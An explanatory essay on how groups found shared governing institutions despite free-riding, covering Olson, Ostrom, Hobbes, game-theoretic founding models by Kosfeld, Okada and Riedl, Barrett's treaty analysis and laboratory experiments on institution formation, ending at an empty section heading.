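# How groups create a shared governing institution before it has any power over them

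## Why is it hard to create an institution that everyone would benefit from?

Economists and political scientists use "institution" to mean a set of rules that the people in a group follow, monitor and enforce. It can be a water board with an office and staff, or just a rota that neighbours hold one another to. Many institutions exist to make people cooperate, by limiting what each member takes or by making each member pay a share. An established institution can penalise members who break its rules, but a proposed one can't, so the people who would live under it have to set it up voluntarily and at their own expense. Each of them may prefer to leave that to the others.

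The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems to find out how some groups come to govern themselves anyway.

When farmers draw water from one canal, they need to keep clearing silt and repairing the banks. A well-kept canal serves every farmer along it, including those who did none of the work. Its upkeep is close to what economists call a public good, a benefit from which the group can exclude nobody and which one person's use does not reduce. The water is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to fence off and each user's take depletes it. Water that one farmer spreads on his field cannot reach his neighbour's. Farmers can free-ride on both the upkeep and the water,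 which means enjoying a shared benefit without bearing a share of the burden. A farmer can skip the digging, or open his gate out of turn. If all of them do this, the canal fails and everyone ends up worse off than if everyone had dug and waited. This is a collective-action problem, a situation in which each member does best by not contributing although all would be better off if all contributed.

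The canal also needs rules. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the second chapter of her book, Ostrom observed that designing and enforcing rules for upkeep is equivalent to providing a local public good. A fair roster benefits every farmer, including those who didn't help arrange it.

### Olson's argument and the usual remedy

Olson began with a competitive industry, where a higher price would benefit every firm and the price would rise if they all produced less. But a single firm that cut its output would hardly move the price and would simply have less to sell. The same problem arises if the producers seek a tariff from the government instead. They need a lobbying organisation, with publicists, organisers and some of the members' own time, but one producer's dues make no noticeable difference, and the tariff will protect him whether he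 paid or not. Olson held that rational, self-interested producers would not help the lobby even if every one of them were convinced that the campaign served his interest.

Olson allowed for exceptions. People can be made to contribute by coercion or by a separate benefit reserved for contributors, such as the sickness pay a trade union offers its members. Small groups may act voluntarily, though they usually do less than would be best for the group, and their largest members contribute more than their share. Ostrom later noted that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", a label that is too strong given these exceptions.

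The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'*, also thought Olson's argument about group size was weaker than it looks. He agreed that larger groups tend to face higher organising costs, but argued that a member's benefit need not shrink as the group grows. More fundamentally, he objected that Olson treats people as choosing once and for all, when they actually choose repeatedly and can respond to what others have done. Taylor thought size hinders cooperation mainly by making it harder for members to respond to each other in this way.

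Large groups usually rely on coercion to solve this problem. Olson pointed out that even with the force of patriotism, no major modern state has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions, so states tax. Ostrom showed how coercion works in a game between two herders who share a meadow that can feed only so many animals. Each herder can graze half that number or as many as he can sell at a profit. The figures are units of profit.

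| What the herders do | No enforcer | Enforcer fines overgrazing 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the limit | 10 each | 10 each |
| One keeps to it, the other overgrazes | −1 and 11 | −1 and 9 |
| Both overgraze | 0 each | −2 each |

Without an enforcer, each herder earns more by overgrazing, whatever the other does. He earns 11 rather than 10 if the other holds back, and 0 rather than −1 if the other overgrazes. Both therefore overgraze and earn nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has one best choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both chosen differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* presents Olson's logic as the same game with many players. With the fine, a herder who overgrazes earns 9 rather than 10 if the other holds back, and −2 rather than −1 if the other overgrazes, so both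 hold back.

The enforcer in this game has to know how much grazing the meadow can sustain and catch every offender. The model also assumes that the enforcer already exists. Ostrom remarked that advocates of central control give little thought to the cost of creating and maintaining such an agency.

### The circle

Thomas Hobbes made the case for an enforcer in *Leviathan* (1651), long before game theory. In Taylor's short version, which he admits is a caricature, everyone prefers peace to a war of all against all, but nobody has reason to restrain himself while others do not, so it is rational for everyone to institute a government strong enough to make everybody keep the peace. The founding act is a covenant, a mutual promise to submit, which people have to make before there is any government to enforce it. Taylor remarks that without some form of coercion, nobody has more incentive to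 keep a promise of restraint than he had to restrain himself before he gave it, and this applies to the covenant too. People who could keep the covenant without enforcement might have kept the peace without it as well. For people who could do neither, the argument gives a reason to want a government but doesn't explain how they get one.

Using sanctions to solve the problem leads to the same circularity. Punishing a free-rider is a burden on the punisher but benefits the whole group, so each member would rather leave it to somebody else. Providing the rules, monitoring and sanctions that would solve a collective-action problem is therefore a collective-action problem itself, known as the second-order problem. Jon Elster, whom Ostrom quotes, asked why a selfish worker should ostracise colleagues who stay out of the union. Rewarding him for it would require somebody to provide the rewards,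 which is a third-order problem.

Bates (1988), in *Contra Contractarianism*, criticized economists who explained institutions by their benefits. In the passages that Ostrom reproduces, he grants that rational people want institutions that leave them better off, but asks why anyone would supply them. Even if new rules benefited everyone equally, each person would try to enjoy them without helping to create them. The proposed institution therefore "is subject to the very incentive problems it is supposed to resolve." If farmers cannot cooperate on digging, they should not be able to cooperate on creating a roster for it either. Bates (2014), in *The New Institutionalism*, still found the field prone to treating the need for an institution as if it explained the institution's creation.

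In textbook theory, firms and states avoid this problem because an entrepreneur or ruler keeps whatever surplus remains after paying the others, and so has reason to draw up the rules, watch for breaches and carry out threats. A group of equals has no such person. It might pay an organiser, but Taylor notes that the organiser's services are also a public good, so the group faces the same problem in paying for them. If an outside body such as a church or a party pays, an earlier group must already have solved its own version of the problem to build that body.

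The difficulty depends on the premise that the second-order problem, creating the institution, is no easier than the first-order problem it is meant to solve. Bates assumed this and found the result puzzling, because people do create institutions, as water users in California did to manage their shared groundwater. The premise is open to doubt. Agreeing on a roster for the digging might take the farmers a few evenings, while the digging itself takes weeks every year. If setting up the rules takes little effort compared with the benefits, one farmer with a large holding may gain enough to do it alone.

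### Supply, commitment and monitoring

Ostrom divided the founders' problem into three puzzles. The first, institutional supply, is who takes on the burden of creating new rules, and why. The second, credible commitment, is how members can make their promises to obey believable. The third, mutual monitoring, is why anyone would spend effort checking on the others.

Commitment is hard because the temptation to break the rule comes later. In a wet spring, a farmer may readily agree to take water by rotation, since his agreement helps persuade others to agree. In a drought, taking water out of turn may save his crop. His return from breaking the rule (B) will then often exceed his return from complying (C), and he complies only if he expects to be caught and C is greater than B − S, where S is the sanction. If he simply weighs the odds, a one-in-four chance of detection means that the sanction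 must be four times as large to have the same effect as certain detection. An outside enforcer could make every promise believable by setting S above the greatest temptation anyone will face. Founders without such an enforcer have to find guards and impose penalties themselves, but patrolling other people's gates takes time and mostly benefits the neighbours.

The puzzles depend on one another. Members cannot trust promises that nobody checks, and without that trust, drafting rules is wasted effort, so nobody drafts them. A group that solves only part of the problem may therefore gain nothing.

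### What founding costs

To create an institution, founders first have to bargain over its rules, which takes time and may end without agreement. They then have to pay for the set-up, including the knowledge it requires. Ostrom notes that fishers learn the shape of their fishing ground through long use, whereas mapping a groundwater basin may require a major investment in geologists and engineers. Founders also have to pay for staff, records and inspections.

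Members who restrain themselves before the others are bound suffer a different kind of loss. The herder who keeps to the limit while his neighbour overgrazes gets −1, but he would get 0 if he overgrazed too. Olson's firm that cuts output alone is in the same position. The loss continues for as long as the restraint does, and where the members compete, the restraint may strengthen those who have not joined.

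Members also accept limits on what they may do in circumstances they cannot foresee. These limits may be hard to undo, since Ostrom held that the deeper rules, which govern how a group changes its other rules, are usually the hardest to change. A wealthy member or a government can pay for the lawyers and the survey, but nobody can hold back or give up future choices on another member's behalf.

All of this comes before the benefits, so Bates describes founding an institution as an investment in which people give up resources now to make later gains larger and more certain. The investment may also bring nothing. McGinnis (2020), in *New Institutional Economics*, observes that collective efforts to change the rules can take a lot of resources and have uncertain effects. Whether the investment looks worthwhile depends on how far ahead a member looks. Ostrom contrasts village fishers, who hope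 their children will fish the same waters, with the operators of large trawlers, who can move along the coast when the catch declines. The same rules are therefore worth less to the trawler operators.

### Disagreement over rules, and the assurance game

Suppose every farmer is willing to dig, pay and wait his turn for water. They may still fail to create the institution because they cannot agree on how to set the turns. Owners of large fields want water in proportion to land, while owners of small ones want equal hours, though both groups prefer either rule to none. Bates argued that when cooperation would sustain itself once reached, people still face a collective dilemma in choosing among several stable arrangements that reward them differently.

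Disagreement over terms is a different obstacle from free-riding. A free-rider hopes that the institution will come into being without him, while the farmer who insists on shares by acreage wants to belong and will contribute, but on his terms. Penalizing people who don't contribute won't settle which terms are right, and people can still free-ride after the group compromises on terms. When a plan needs everyone, a member can also use refusal to bargain. Olson argued that a single holdout may then demand most of the gain. He saw this chiefly in cartels, where one firm outside the agreement can take the members' customers. A lobby seeking a tariff can usually go ahead without every firm, because those that stay out can benefit from the tariff without taking anything from the others. Formal participation models deal with how many members must join before joining is worthwhile.

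The herders' problem changes if one who overgrazes alone earns 9 instead of 11, perhaps because his neighbours shun him, and the other payoffs without an enforcer stay the same. Holding back is now the better reply if the other herder holds back (10 against 9), but overgrazing is still better if the other overgrazes (0 against −1). This is an assurance game, in which each will cooperate if sure that the others will. Neither herder wants to cheat, yet both may overgraze for years because neither trusts the other to stop. With these figures, a herder does better to hold back if he thinks it more likely than not that his neighbour will too.

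In an assurance game, founders only need to convince people that everyone else will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, people would still be tempted to cheat even if they knew this, so something has to change the payoffs.

Ostrom thought that scholars had been too quick to see prisoner's dilemmas, and that this had made them too pessimistic. Taylor also thought that important classes of public-goods problems are better described as assurance games or games of chicken. In chicken, each player would rather leave the work to others but would do it himself if nobody else did. Taylor argued that people can keep cooperating even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it indefinitely with the same people, care enough about the future, and cooperate only as long as others do. He called this cooperation precarious because each person has to know how the others have behaved. Bates drew on work on repeated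 games to reach a similar conclusion, that trust and a sense of community help solve the problem of supply.

These results show that groups can found an institution without an enforcer, but they don't predict which groups will succeed. Ostrom wrote in 1990 that no coherent theory predicted this, and *Public Economies and the Endogenous Choice of Institutions* (Zambrano and Holder, 2018) still treated her question as open. Its own model of how people choose among institutions assumes that they can sign binding agreements, so it takes the commitment problem as already solved.

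## When does it pay to join an institution that does not yet exist?

When neighbours propose a canal board, a farmer can say he is willing to join, see how many others have said the same, and then decide whether to commit. Game theorists have modelled the founding of institutions as this kind of sequence. In their models, self-interested people can create a sanctioning institution (a body that can penalise members who break its rules) without an outside enforcer, but the institution often leaves out some of the people who benefit from it.

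Okada (1993), in *The Possibility of Cooperation in an n-Person Prisoners' Dilemma with Institutional Arrangements*, modelled people who can negotiate before they act about creating an enforcement agency and how to cooperate. In his model, each person becomes less likely to take part in the negotiations as the group grows, and the probability approaches zero in very large groups. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) extended this model in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. Members bargain over the level of punishment in the original model, as Okada (2015) explained in *Cooperation and Institution in Games*, but the 2009 version fixes it in advance, which makes the decision to join easier to study on its own.

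### The founding game

Each of n players starts with w units and can contribute any of them to a public good. A contributed unit returns a units to every player, including the one who gave it. Because a is less than 1, a player always loses by contributing, whatever the others do. Because n × a is greater than 1, the group gains. A player who contributes g ends up with

w − g + a × (the sum of everyone's contributions).

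The game has three stages. In the participation stage, all players announce simultaneously whether they are willing to join an institution that will make its members contribute. In the implementation stage, the willing players learn how many they are and vote on whether to set it up, which requires unanimity. In the contribution stage, if the vote has passed, members who contribute less than everything pay a fine equal to the amount they kept back. Keeping back a unit gains a member only 1 − a, which is less than the fine of 1, so members contribute in full. Outsiders face no fine and contribute nothing. If the vote has failed, the same is true of all players.

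Setting up the institution costs c units, which the members split equally.

These rules leave out much of what makes founding hard in practice. The players are identical and know one another's payoffs, so they only have to bargain over who joins. The fine is automatic, so nobody has to monitor the members. Nobody pays or restrains himself until the vote has passed, so no founder risks acting alone. Unlike a farmer who takes water out of turn, an outsider does not use up what the members provide. But the model keeps the second-order problem, since each player would like the others to found the institution without him.

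To solve the game, one starts from the end. If s members go ahead, each ends up with a × s × w − c/s. If the vote fails, each keeps w. Going ahead therefore pays when

a × s × w − c/s > w.

Kosfeld and colleagues write s* for the smallest number of members that satisfies this condition. The group is large enough to reach s* only if c is less than (a × n − 1) × n × w, the total gain when everyone contributes. Above that cost, the institution isn't worth founding.

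### Four players

Suppose four players hold 1 unit each, and each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player. With no institution, each player keeps 1 unit. The table shows what each player ends up with when some of them bind themselves to contribute.

| Members | Each outsider | Each member, no set-up cost | Each member, cost 0.3 | Each member, cost 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
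| 3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | none | 1.6 | 1.525 | 1.375 |

Without a set-up cost, two members would each end up with less than the 1 they started with, so two are not enough. Three members get 1.2 each, while the outsider gets 2.2 because he keeps his own unit and shares in the return on theirs. If all four join, each gets 1.6. This is the best outcome for the group as a whole, but any one of them could raise his payoff to 2.2 by dropping out if the other three carried on. With a set-up cost of 0.3, three members still end up with more than they started with, at 1.1 each, and the fourth still does better outside.

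In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his own. Kosfeld and colleagues proved that the founding game has an equilibrium for every size of institution from s* up to the whole group. With a cost of 0.3, the players might form an institution of three or four. There are also always equilibria in which no institution forms. A player who expects somebody else to vote no cannot change the result, so he has no reason to vote yes. If all the players think this way, the proposal fails even though all of them would gain from it.

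Requiring a strict equilibrium, in which any player who changed his choice would be worse off, narrows the possibilities. It rules out voting no out of indifference, so the participants go ahead whenever they would gain. Only an institution of size s* then remains. In any larger institution, a member can leave and still enjoy what the rest provide. At s*, any member's refusal to join would prevent the institution from forming, so each one joins. With a cost of 0.3, the prediction is three members and one outsider.

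The players still have to settle who the outsider will be. He gets twice as much as a member, so everybody wants the role, but if two players hold out for it the institution fails, as in a game of chicken. If the players can talk, they might take turns or draw lots. If they can't, each may join with some probability. With no set-up cost, each of the four joins half the time in equilibrium, and at least three of them join in only 5 cases out of 16. With ten players and the same return, each joins about 11% of the time and the institution forms in about 8% of cases. With a hundred players, each joins less than 1% of the time. Okada had found the same pattern in his 1993 model.

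The four players could hold out for full membership if each of them voted yes only when all four had signed up. A player who dropped out would then get 1 instead of 2.2, so he would stay in. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in the working-paper version of *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, used a strategy of this kind to show that larger institutions can be equilibria. But carrying out the threat would lower the players' own payoffs. If one player does drop out, the other three can get 1.1 each by going ahead without him, or 1 each by voting no as they threatened. For a player who cares only about his own payoff, voting no at that point is never better than voting yes and is sometimes worse. The fourth player can work this out too, and may drop out anyway.

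### How a higher cost can widen membership

If the set-up cost rises to 0.9, three members would get only 0.9 each, less than they started with, so three players on their own would vote the institution down. Four members would get 1.375 each, and every player is now pivotal. A player who drops out no longer gets 2.2, because the other three would vote the institution down and he would be left with 1, so he does better to stay. With these payoffs, all four players are pivotal for any cost from 0.6 up to just below 2.4.

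At the higher cost, an outsider would still get 2.2 if three others carried on without him, but they no longer would, so he cannot free-ride. The higher cost also makes signing up safe. Participants vote down any institution that would leave them worse off, and nobody pays unless the vote passes, so a player who says yes at a cost of 0.9 can never end up with less than if he had said no.

The extra expense doesn't necessarily leave the group worse off. At a cost of 0.3, three members have 1.1 units each and one outsider has 2.2, for a total of 5.5. At a cost of 0.9, four members have 1.375 each, which also totals 5.5. At costs between 0.6 and 0.9, the group's total is higher than at 0.3. The three players who would have joined at 0.3 are better off, and the one who would have stayed out is worse off.

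All of this assumes that when a player leaves, the others find out in time, reconsider, and abandon an institution that no longer pays. That is plausible before the money is spent but much less so afterwards. If the 0.9 has gone on a survey and a building that the members cannot sell, the three who remain get 1.2 each from contributing, compared with 1 if they stop, so they carry on and the fourth can leave after all. A one-off cost therefore keeps all four pivotal only until they have paid it, while a cost due every season would keep them pivotal throughout. The model also assumes that a smaller institution costs as much as a larger one. If three players could run a simpler version for less than 0.6, the fourth could again free-ride on them.

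A small group may find it hard to cut the cost of enforcement. In *Social Development Promoted by Cooperation*, Okada (1999) replaced the automatic fine with an enforcer chosen by lot from the participants. The enforcer does not contribute to the public good, and the others pay his wage. Okada found that only the smallest workable organisation forms, and that none forms if the population is below that size. In the example, the enforcer would need a wage of at least 1, since he could otherwise keep his own unit. In a group of four, the three contributors would then have about 0.87 each, less than the unit each could have kept, so the group would not be workable. A group of five would be, with 1.35 for each of the four contributors, and all five members would be pivotal.

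Under a minimum participation threshold, nobody is bound until a stated number has joined. This works on the same principle as a high cost, but without using up resources. It has the same weakness as the four players' threat, since members who would gain from going ahead without the missing member may be tempted to waive the threshold.

### Stable coalitions and Barrett's result

Economists who study cartels and environmental treaties usually express the same reasoning as two conditions on a coalition, the set of players who have joined. M(s) is what a member gets when the coalition has s members, and O(s) is what an outsider gets.

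- Internal stability: no member gains by leaving, so M(s) ≥ O(s − 1).
- External stability: no outsider gains by joining, so O(s) ≥ M(s + 1).

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement*, a paper on pollution that accumulates over time, adds that each country takes the others' membership decisions as given, though the others can still change their actions. When one member leaves a coalition of three in the four-player game, the remaining two stop contributing because a coalition of two does not gain from contributing.

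With a set-up cost of 0.3, a coalition of three is stable. A member gets 1.1 and would get 1 by leaving, while the outsider gets 2.2 and would get 1.525 by joining. A coalition of four is not internally stable at that cost, because a member gets 1.525 and could get 2.2 by leaving. If the cost is 0.9, the coalition of four is internally stable. Kosfeld and colleagues point out that their strict equilibrium mirrors internal stability.

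Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applies this kind of analysis to treaties between countries, which no third party can enforce. In one of his models, the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the actions of non-signatories are determined together. In the other, countries meet repeatedly and cannot rely on a punishment they would all prefer to call off when the time came. Barrett found in both models that when many countries share the resource, treaties can achieve little more than countries would without cooperating. Kosfeld and colleagues cite him for the related finding that a self-enforcing agreement may support only a small subgroup of signatories.

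The founding game is simpler than Barrett's models, but it helps explain why the number of players, n, matters. The condition that determines s* does not contain n. If a hundred players each held 1 unit, with a contributed unit still returning 0.4 to everyone and no set-up cost, the minimum would still be three members. Those three would end up with 1.2 each, and the other ninety-seven with 2.2 each. If all hundred contributed, each would have 40.

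In a group of a hundred, a set-up cost high enough to make every player pivotal would use up almost the entire gain. The cost would have to exceed 3,800 units before ninety-nine players could not profitably go ahead without the last one, and each player would then be left with less than 1.8. An institution that rests on self-interest alone is therefore either tiny or hardly worth having in a group of this size. A set-up cost works fairly well in a group of four, where at a cost of 0.6 everyone joins and ends up with 1.45.

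One response is to make staying out less attractive. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a new climate treaty would have to enforce participation as well as compliance, and considered trade restrictions as a way to do both. In the four-player game with a cost of 0.3, the outsider gains 0.675 by staying out, so any larger penalty would bring him in. But Barrett warned that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Cutting off trade usually hurts both sides, which gives members a reason not to carry out the threat. Barrett recommended splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

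The members could also pay the outsider to join. His joining raises the payoff of each of the three from 1.1 to 1.525. If each of them gives him 0.225, he gets 2.2, the same as he would have had outside, and they keep 1.3 each. But each of the three would rather be the one who receives the payment, and may refuse to join without it. The arrangement works only if the three have bound themselves before they start bargaining with the fourth.

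### Playing more than once

If the players meet repeatedly, rather than once as assumed so far, Taylor's point about repeated play applies, and they may not need a body that imposes fines. Suppose each member contributes until someone stops, and then stops for good. In a group of three with no set-up cost, a member who stops first gets 1.8 instead of 1.2 for one round, and then 1 instead of 1.2 in every later round. He has no reason to stop if he values a unit in the next round at 0.75 or more of a unit now. In a group of four, he would lose 0.6 instead of 0.2 in each later round, so 0.5 is enough, which makes a larger group easier to hold together once it exists.

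Repetition alone does not determine whether the larger group forms, because patient players can sustain a group of any size from s* upwards, or no cooperation at all. Even a fixed number of rounds widens the range of outcomes. Kosfeld and colleagues showed in their working paper that any sequence of institution sizes, each either zero or at least s*, can be an equilibrium of the repeated founding game. With a cost of 0.3, the four players might take turns being the outsider. This would be fair, but each would average 1.375 a round, less than the 1.525 each would get if everyone joined every time.

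The prediction is sharper in a 2012 model by Maruta and Okada, which Okada describes in his review. In each round, outsiders can ask to join the existing group, which expands only if all the old and new members agree. Members contribute on the all-or-nothing basis just described. If the players are patient enough, the group keeps growing until no expansion would leave everybody better off.

With ten players, the same payoffs as before and no set-up cost, each outsider has 2.2 once three players have formed a group. No outsider wants to join alone, since four members get only 1.6 each. But if three join together, all six members get 2.4. Three more could then join, because each has 3.4 as an outsider and would get 3.6 in a group of nine. The tenth player stays out, since he has 4.6 and would get only 4 as a member. Depending on where it starts, the group ends up with eight, nine or ten members,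 compared with three in the one-off game. With only four players, the process can stop at three members, because the last player would be worse off if he joined.

This model reaches nearly everyone, unlike Barrett's repeated game, largely because of what the players may reconsider. Maruta and Okada let them renegotiate who belongs to the group, but not the punishment. If one member stops cooperating, all cooperation ends for good, and nobody can propose a fresh start. Barrett required punishments that countries would still be willing to carry out when the time came. Maruta and Okada also assume that members never leave the group, that a failed attempt at expansion leaves the existing group intact, and that everyone can see everyone else's past actions. The first of these assumptions rules out the exit that makes large coalitions unstable in the one-off game. The result is therefore most relevant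 where withdrawal is difficult and breaches are easy to see.

### Players who care about fairness

The prediction of three members and one outsider assumes that the three don't mind the outsider having twice as much as they do. Kosfeld and colleagues also solved the game for players who dislike inequality, using a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In this model, a player's satisfaction is his payoff minus a penalty for being behind. The penalty is α, which measures how much he minds being behind, multiplied by the amount by which others are ahead of him, averaged over all the other players.

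With a set-up cost of 0.3, each member of an institution of three has 1.1, which is 0.1 more than he would have with no institution. The outsider is 1.1 ahead of him, a gap of about 0.37 when averaged over the three other players. If α, the weight he gives to being behind, is above roughly 0.27, the gap outweighs the gain and he votes no. Purely selfish players would be bluffing if they threatened to reject anything short of full membership, but he would want to carry out that threat.

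One such player isn't enough, because he could be the outsider, and the other three would go ahead without objecting. With two, every group of three contains at least one person who will veto it, so no player can expect to free-ride. Full membership then becomes a strict equilibrium. It is also the only institution that can form in this example, because two members can never cover their costs. The players may still end up with nothing, since each may expect the others to vote no.

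A more valuable public good makes it harder to hold out for full membership, so people put up with free-riders when there is a lot to gain. If a contributed unit returns 0.65 to everyone instead of 0.4, three members get 1.85 each after costs. The outsider still gets 1.1 more than they do, but a member who votes no to prevent that gap gives up 0.85, so he would have to dislike the gap much more than he would at 0.4.

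Some people also dislike being ahead of others. In the model, a player whose dislike is strong enough joins even when he could free-ride. If he stays out, he may contribute anyway, which gives the members less reason to reject an institution he hasn't joined.

Concern for fairness can therefore either produce an institution that includes everyone or prevent one from forming. If one player refuses to join for reasons of his own, three selfish players would found the institution without him and gain 0.1 each, while three who resent the outsider would not found it. Kosfeld and colleagues found both wider membership and more rejections in their experiment than the selfish version of the model predicts. They compare the rejections with the reaction when the United States withdrew in 2001 from the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Australia's environment minister, Robert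 Hill, responded that he did not think the protocol would succeed without the United States. His remark may reflect a sense of unfairness, but a minister who cared only about his own country's payoff could have said the same if he thought the United States was pivotal.

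## Do people found such institutions in experiments?

The founding game has several equilibria, so economists have had people play it and similar games for money to see what groups do. Groups of four often create an institution, and their members usually insist that everybody join. Groups of eight or twelve mostly fail to create one when their members insist on the same thing.

Toshio Yamagishi (1986) ran an early experiment on the second-order problem. Members of a small group could contribute to a public good and could also pay into a common fund used to penalise low contributors. Although each player could have left the others to finance the fund, players paid into it, and cooperation rose. But Kosfeld and colleagues count this study among those in which the researcher imposes the institution. Players chose how much to give the fund but could not escape its penalties by declining to join.

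### Groups of four

Kosfeld and colleagues tested the founding game in Amsterdam. Each player received 20 points a round and played 20 rounds with the same three people. An institution cost 2 points, split among its members. Eleven groups played a version in which each contributed point returned 0.4 points to every player, and another eleven played one in which it returned 0.65. A further 19 groups played with the same returns but could not found an institution. To keep the game simple, the computer made members contribute everything instead of fining them if they didn't. In an extra treatment with real fines, players learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same.

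At the lower return, groups formed an institution in 95 of 220 rounds, or 43%. At the higher return, they formed one in 132 of the 216 rounds in which anybody signed up, or 61%. The institution covered all four players in 83% of cases at the lower return and 68% at the higher one, whereas selfish players would have stopped at three members and two, respectively. The table shows how often the players who signed up then approved the institution, which they had to do unanimously.

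| Players who signed up | Approved, return of 0.4 | Approved, return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% of 34 proposals | 38% of 40 |
| 3 | 23% of 65 | 37% of 59 |
| 4 | 69% of 114 | 91% of 99 |

At the lower return, three players who founded the institution without the remaining player would have had about 23 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The outsider would have had 44. Groups rejected this arrangement about three times out of four. At the higher return, the three would have had 38 each and the outsider 59, and groups still rejected it more than half the time.

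Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to fairness. Groups accepted a free-rider more often at the higher return, where each of the three lost about 18 points by vetoing instead of 3, which fits this explanation. They also considered whether players had aimed for a smaller institution and overshot. This seems unlikely, because players who signed up estimated, on average, a more than 60% chance that all four would.

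A veto could also have been a tactic. The same four people met for 20 rounds, so refusing once might teach the outsider that he had nothing to gain by waiting. At the lower return, each of the other three would have 31.5 points a round if he then joined, compared with 23 without him. Resentment and tactics lead to the same vote, and the experiment doesn't fully separate them. Either way, many players carried out a threat that they would have dropped under the selfish version of the model. Full membership also became more common with practice. At the lower return, it accounted for 70% of the institutions formed in the first five rounds and 86% of those in the last five.

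At the lower return, the option to found an institution more than doubled average contributions, from 5.0 points to 10.6. Without the option, contributions fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last. At the higher return, contributions averaged 12.4 points without the option and 14.1 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Failed attempts to form an institution may reduce giving somewhat, but the evidence is weak. When groups at the higher return failed to form one, players gave 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 for players who never had the option. That difference was only marginally significant, and there was almost no difference at the lower return. The groups that failed most often may also have been less cooperative to begin with.

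### Moving to an institution that already exists

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, let people move between two sets of rules instead of asking them to agree on one. The 84 players, in seven populations of twelve, repeatedly chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could reward contributors and punish free-riders. Most avoided the sanctions at first, but in the end the whole population moved to the group that had them and cooperated strongly there.

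Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. The original result held in five of them and was weaker in the other two, but still favoured sanctions.

This is good evidence that people come to prefer living under sanctions once they have tried living with and without them. It is weaker evidence that people found such institutions, because the experimenters set up both groups. A player who stayed in the group without sanctions also got no share of what the other group produced. Kosfeld and colleagues point out that designs of this kind largely remove the second-order problem, since nobody can free-ride on other people's membership. In this respect they are more like a members-only swimming club than the upkeep of a canal, which also benefits people who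 don't contribute.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, also let people choose between sets of rules, but made them pay for a sanctioning fund in advance. They divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, which played 50 rounds of what they called the Mutual Aid game. A player could give 1 unit to the others in his game, and the experimenters tripled it before sharing it among them. He got nothing back from his own gift. In each round, players chose one of four options:

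- a game without punishment;
- a game in which contributors could pay 0.5 units to fine a free-rider 1 unit;
- a game with a sanctioning fund, which cost 0.5 units to support and fined each offender 1 unit for every player who had paid in;
- sitting out, for a safe 0.5 units.

In nine of the groups, the fund fined only players who had given nothing to the others. In the other nine, it also fined players who had given to the others but not to the fund. The fund became established in six of the nine groups with the stricter rule and in none of the nine with the milder one. Under both rules, a player who gave to the others could save 0.5 units a round by not paying into the fund. The milder rule did not fine him for this, but the stricter one fined him 1 unit for every player who had paid.

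The fund was expensive because players had to pay for it even when there was nobody to punish. If everyone complied, each player earned 1.5 units a round, compared with 2 in a game where contributors could fine free-riders but had nobody to fine. A clear majority chose that game in the first round. Where the fund took hold, it did so later, as players saw how many had chosen each option and how they had fared. There was no discussion or vote. Players also had 25 practice rounds, which people founding a real institution don't get.

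The stricter rule solves the problem of members who leave others to pay the dues, but not the problem of outsiders, because a player who stayed out of the fund's game received nothing from the people in it.

### Groups of eight and twelve

Most experiments that let people free-ride on an institution by staying out of it have used groups of about four. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) compared groups of four, eight and twelve. Each of the 308 players, all students in Germany, played 20 rounds at one group size. Players had 10 points a round, and each member paid 1 point if an institution formed. The stages and the unanimity rule were the same as in the Amsterdam experiment.

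Each contributed point was worth 2.4 points to the group, whatever its size, so each player got back 0.6 points in groups of four, 0.3 in groups of eight and 0.2 in groups of twelve. As a result, in groups of every size, an institution became worthwhile for its members once half the group had joined, and full membership gave everyone 23 points. Selfish players would therefore have behaved the same way in all three group sizes.

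The English translation of the instructions gives a return of 0.15 for groups of twelve. This is probably a misprint because, according to the same instructions, each contributed point adds 2.4 points in total. If players did receive 0.15, an institution was worth less in the largest groups, but the results for groups of eight would not be affected.

The counts in the table follow from the percentages that Detemple and Kosfeld report.

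| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Rounds played | 280 | 300 | 220 |
| Rounds in which an institution formed | 109 (39%) | 44 (15%) | 25 (11%) |
| Everybody signed up | 99 rounds, 60 approved | 35 rounds, 30 approved | 5 rounds, 3 approved |
| At least three-quarters signed up, but not everybody | 72 rounds, 32 approved | 95 rounds, 10 approved | 94 rounds, 12 approved |
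| Fewer signed up | 97 rounds, 17 approved | 167 rounds, 4 approved | 121 rounds, 10 approved |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |

Nearly all of the drop came when the number of players rose from four to eight. The further drop from 15% to 11% could be due to chance. Practice helped only a little, since the figures for the second half of the experiment were 43%, 17% and 15%.

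In the larger groups, institutions formed in one round out of seven or nine, so Detemple and Kosfeld's description of them as almost never forming slightly overstates the result. Only five of the fifteen groups of eight ever got everybody to sign up, and those five groups produced 30 of the 44 institutions. Some of the institutions in groups of twelve covered less than half the players, too few for members to recover what they put in.

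### The veto and the holdouts

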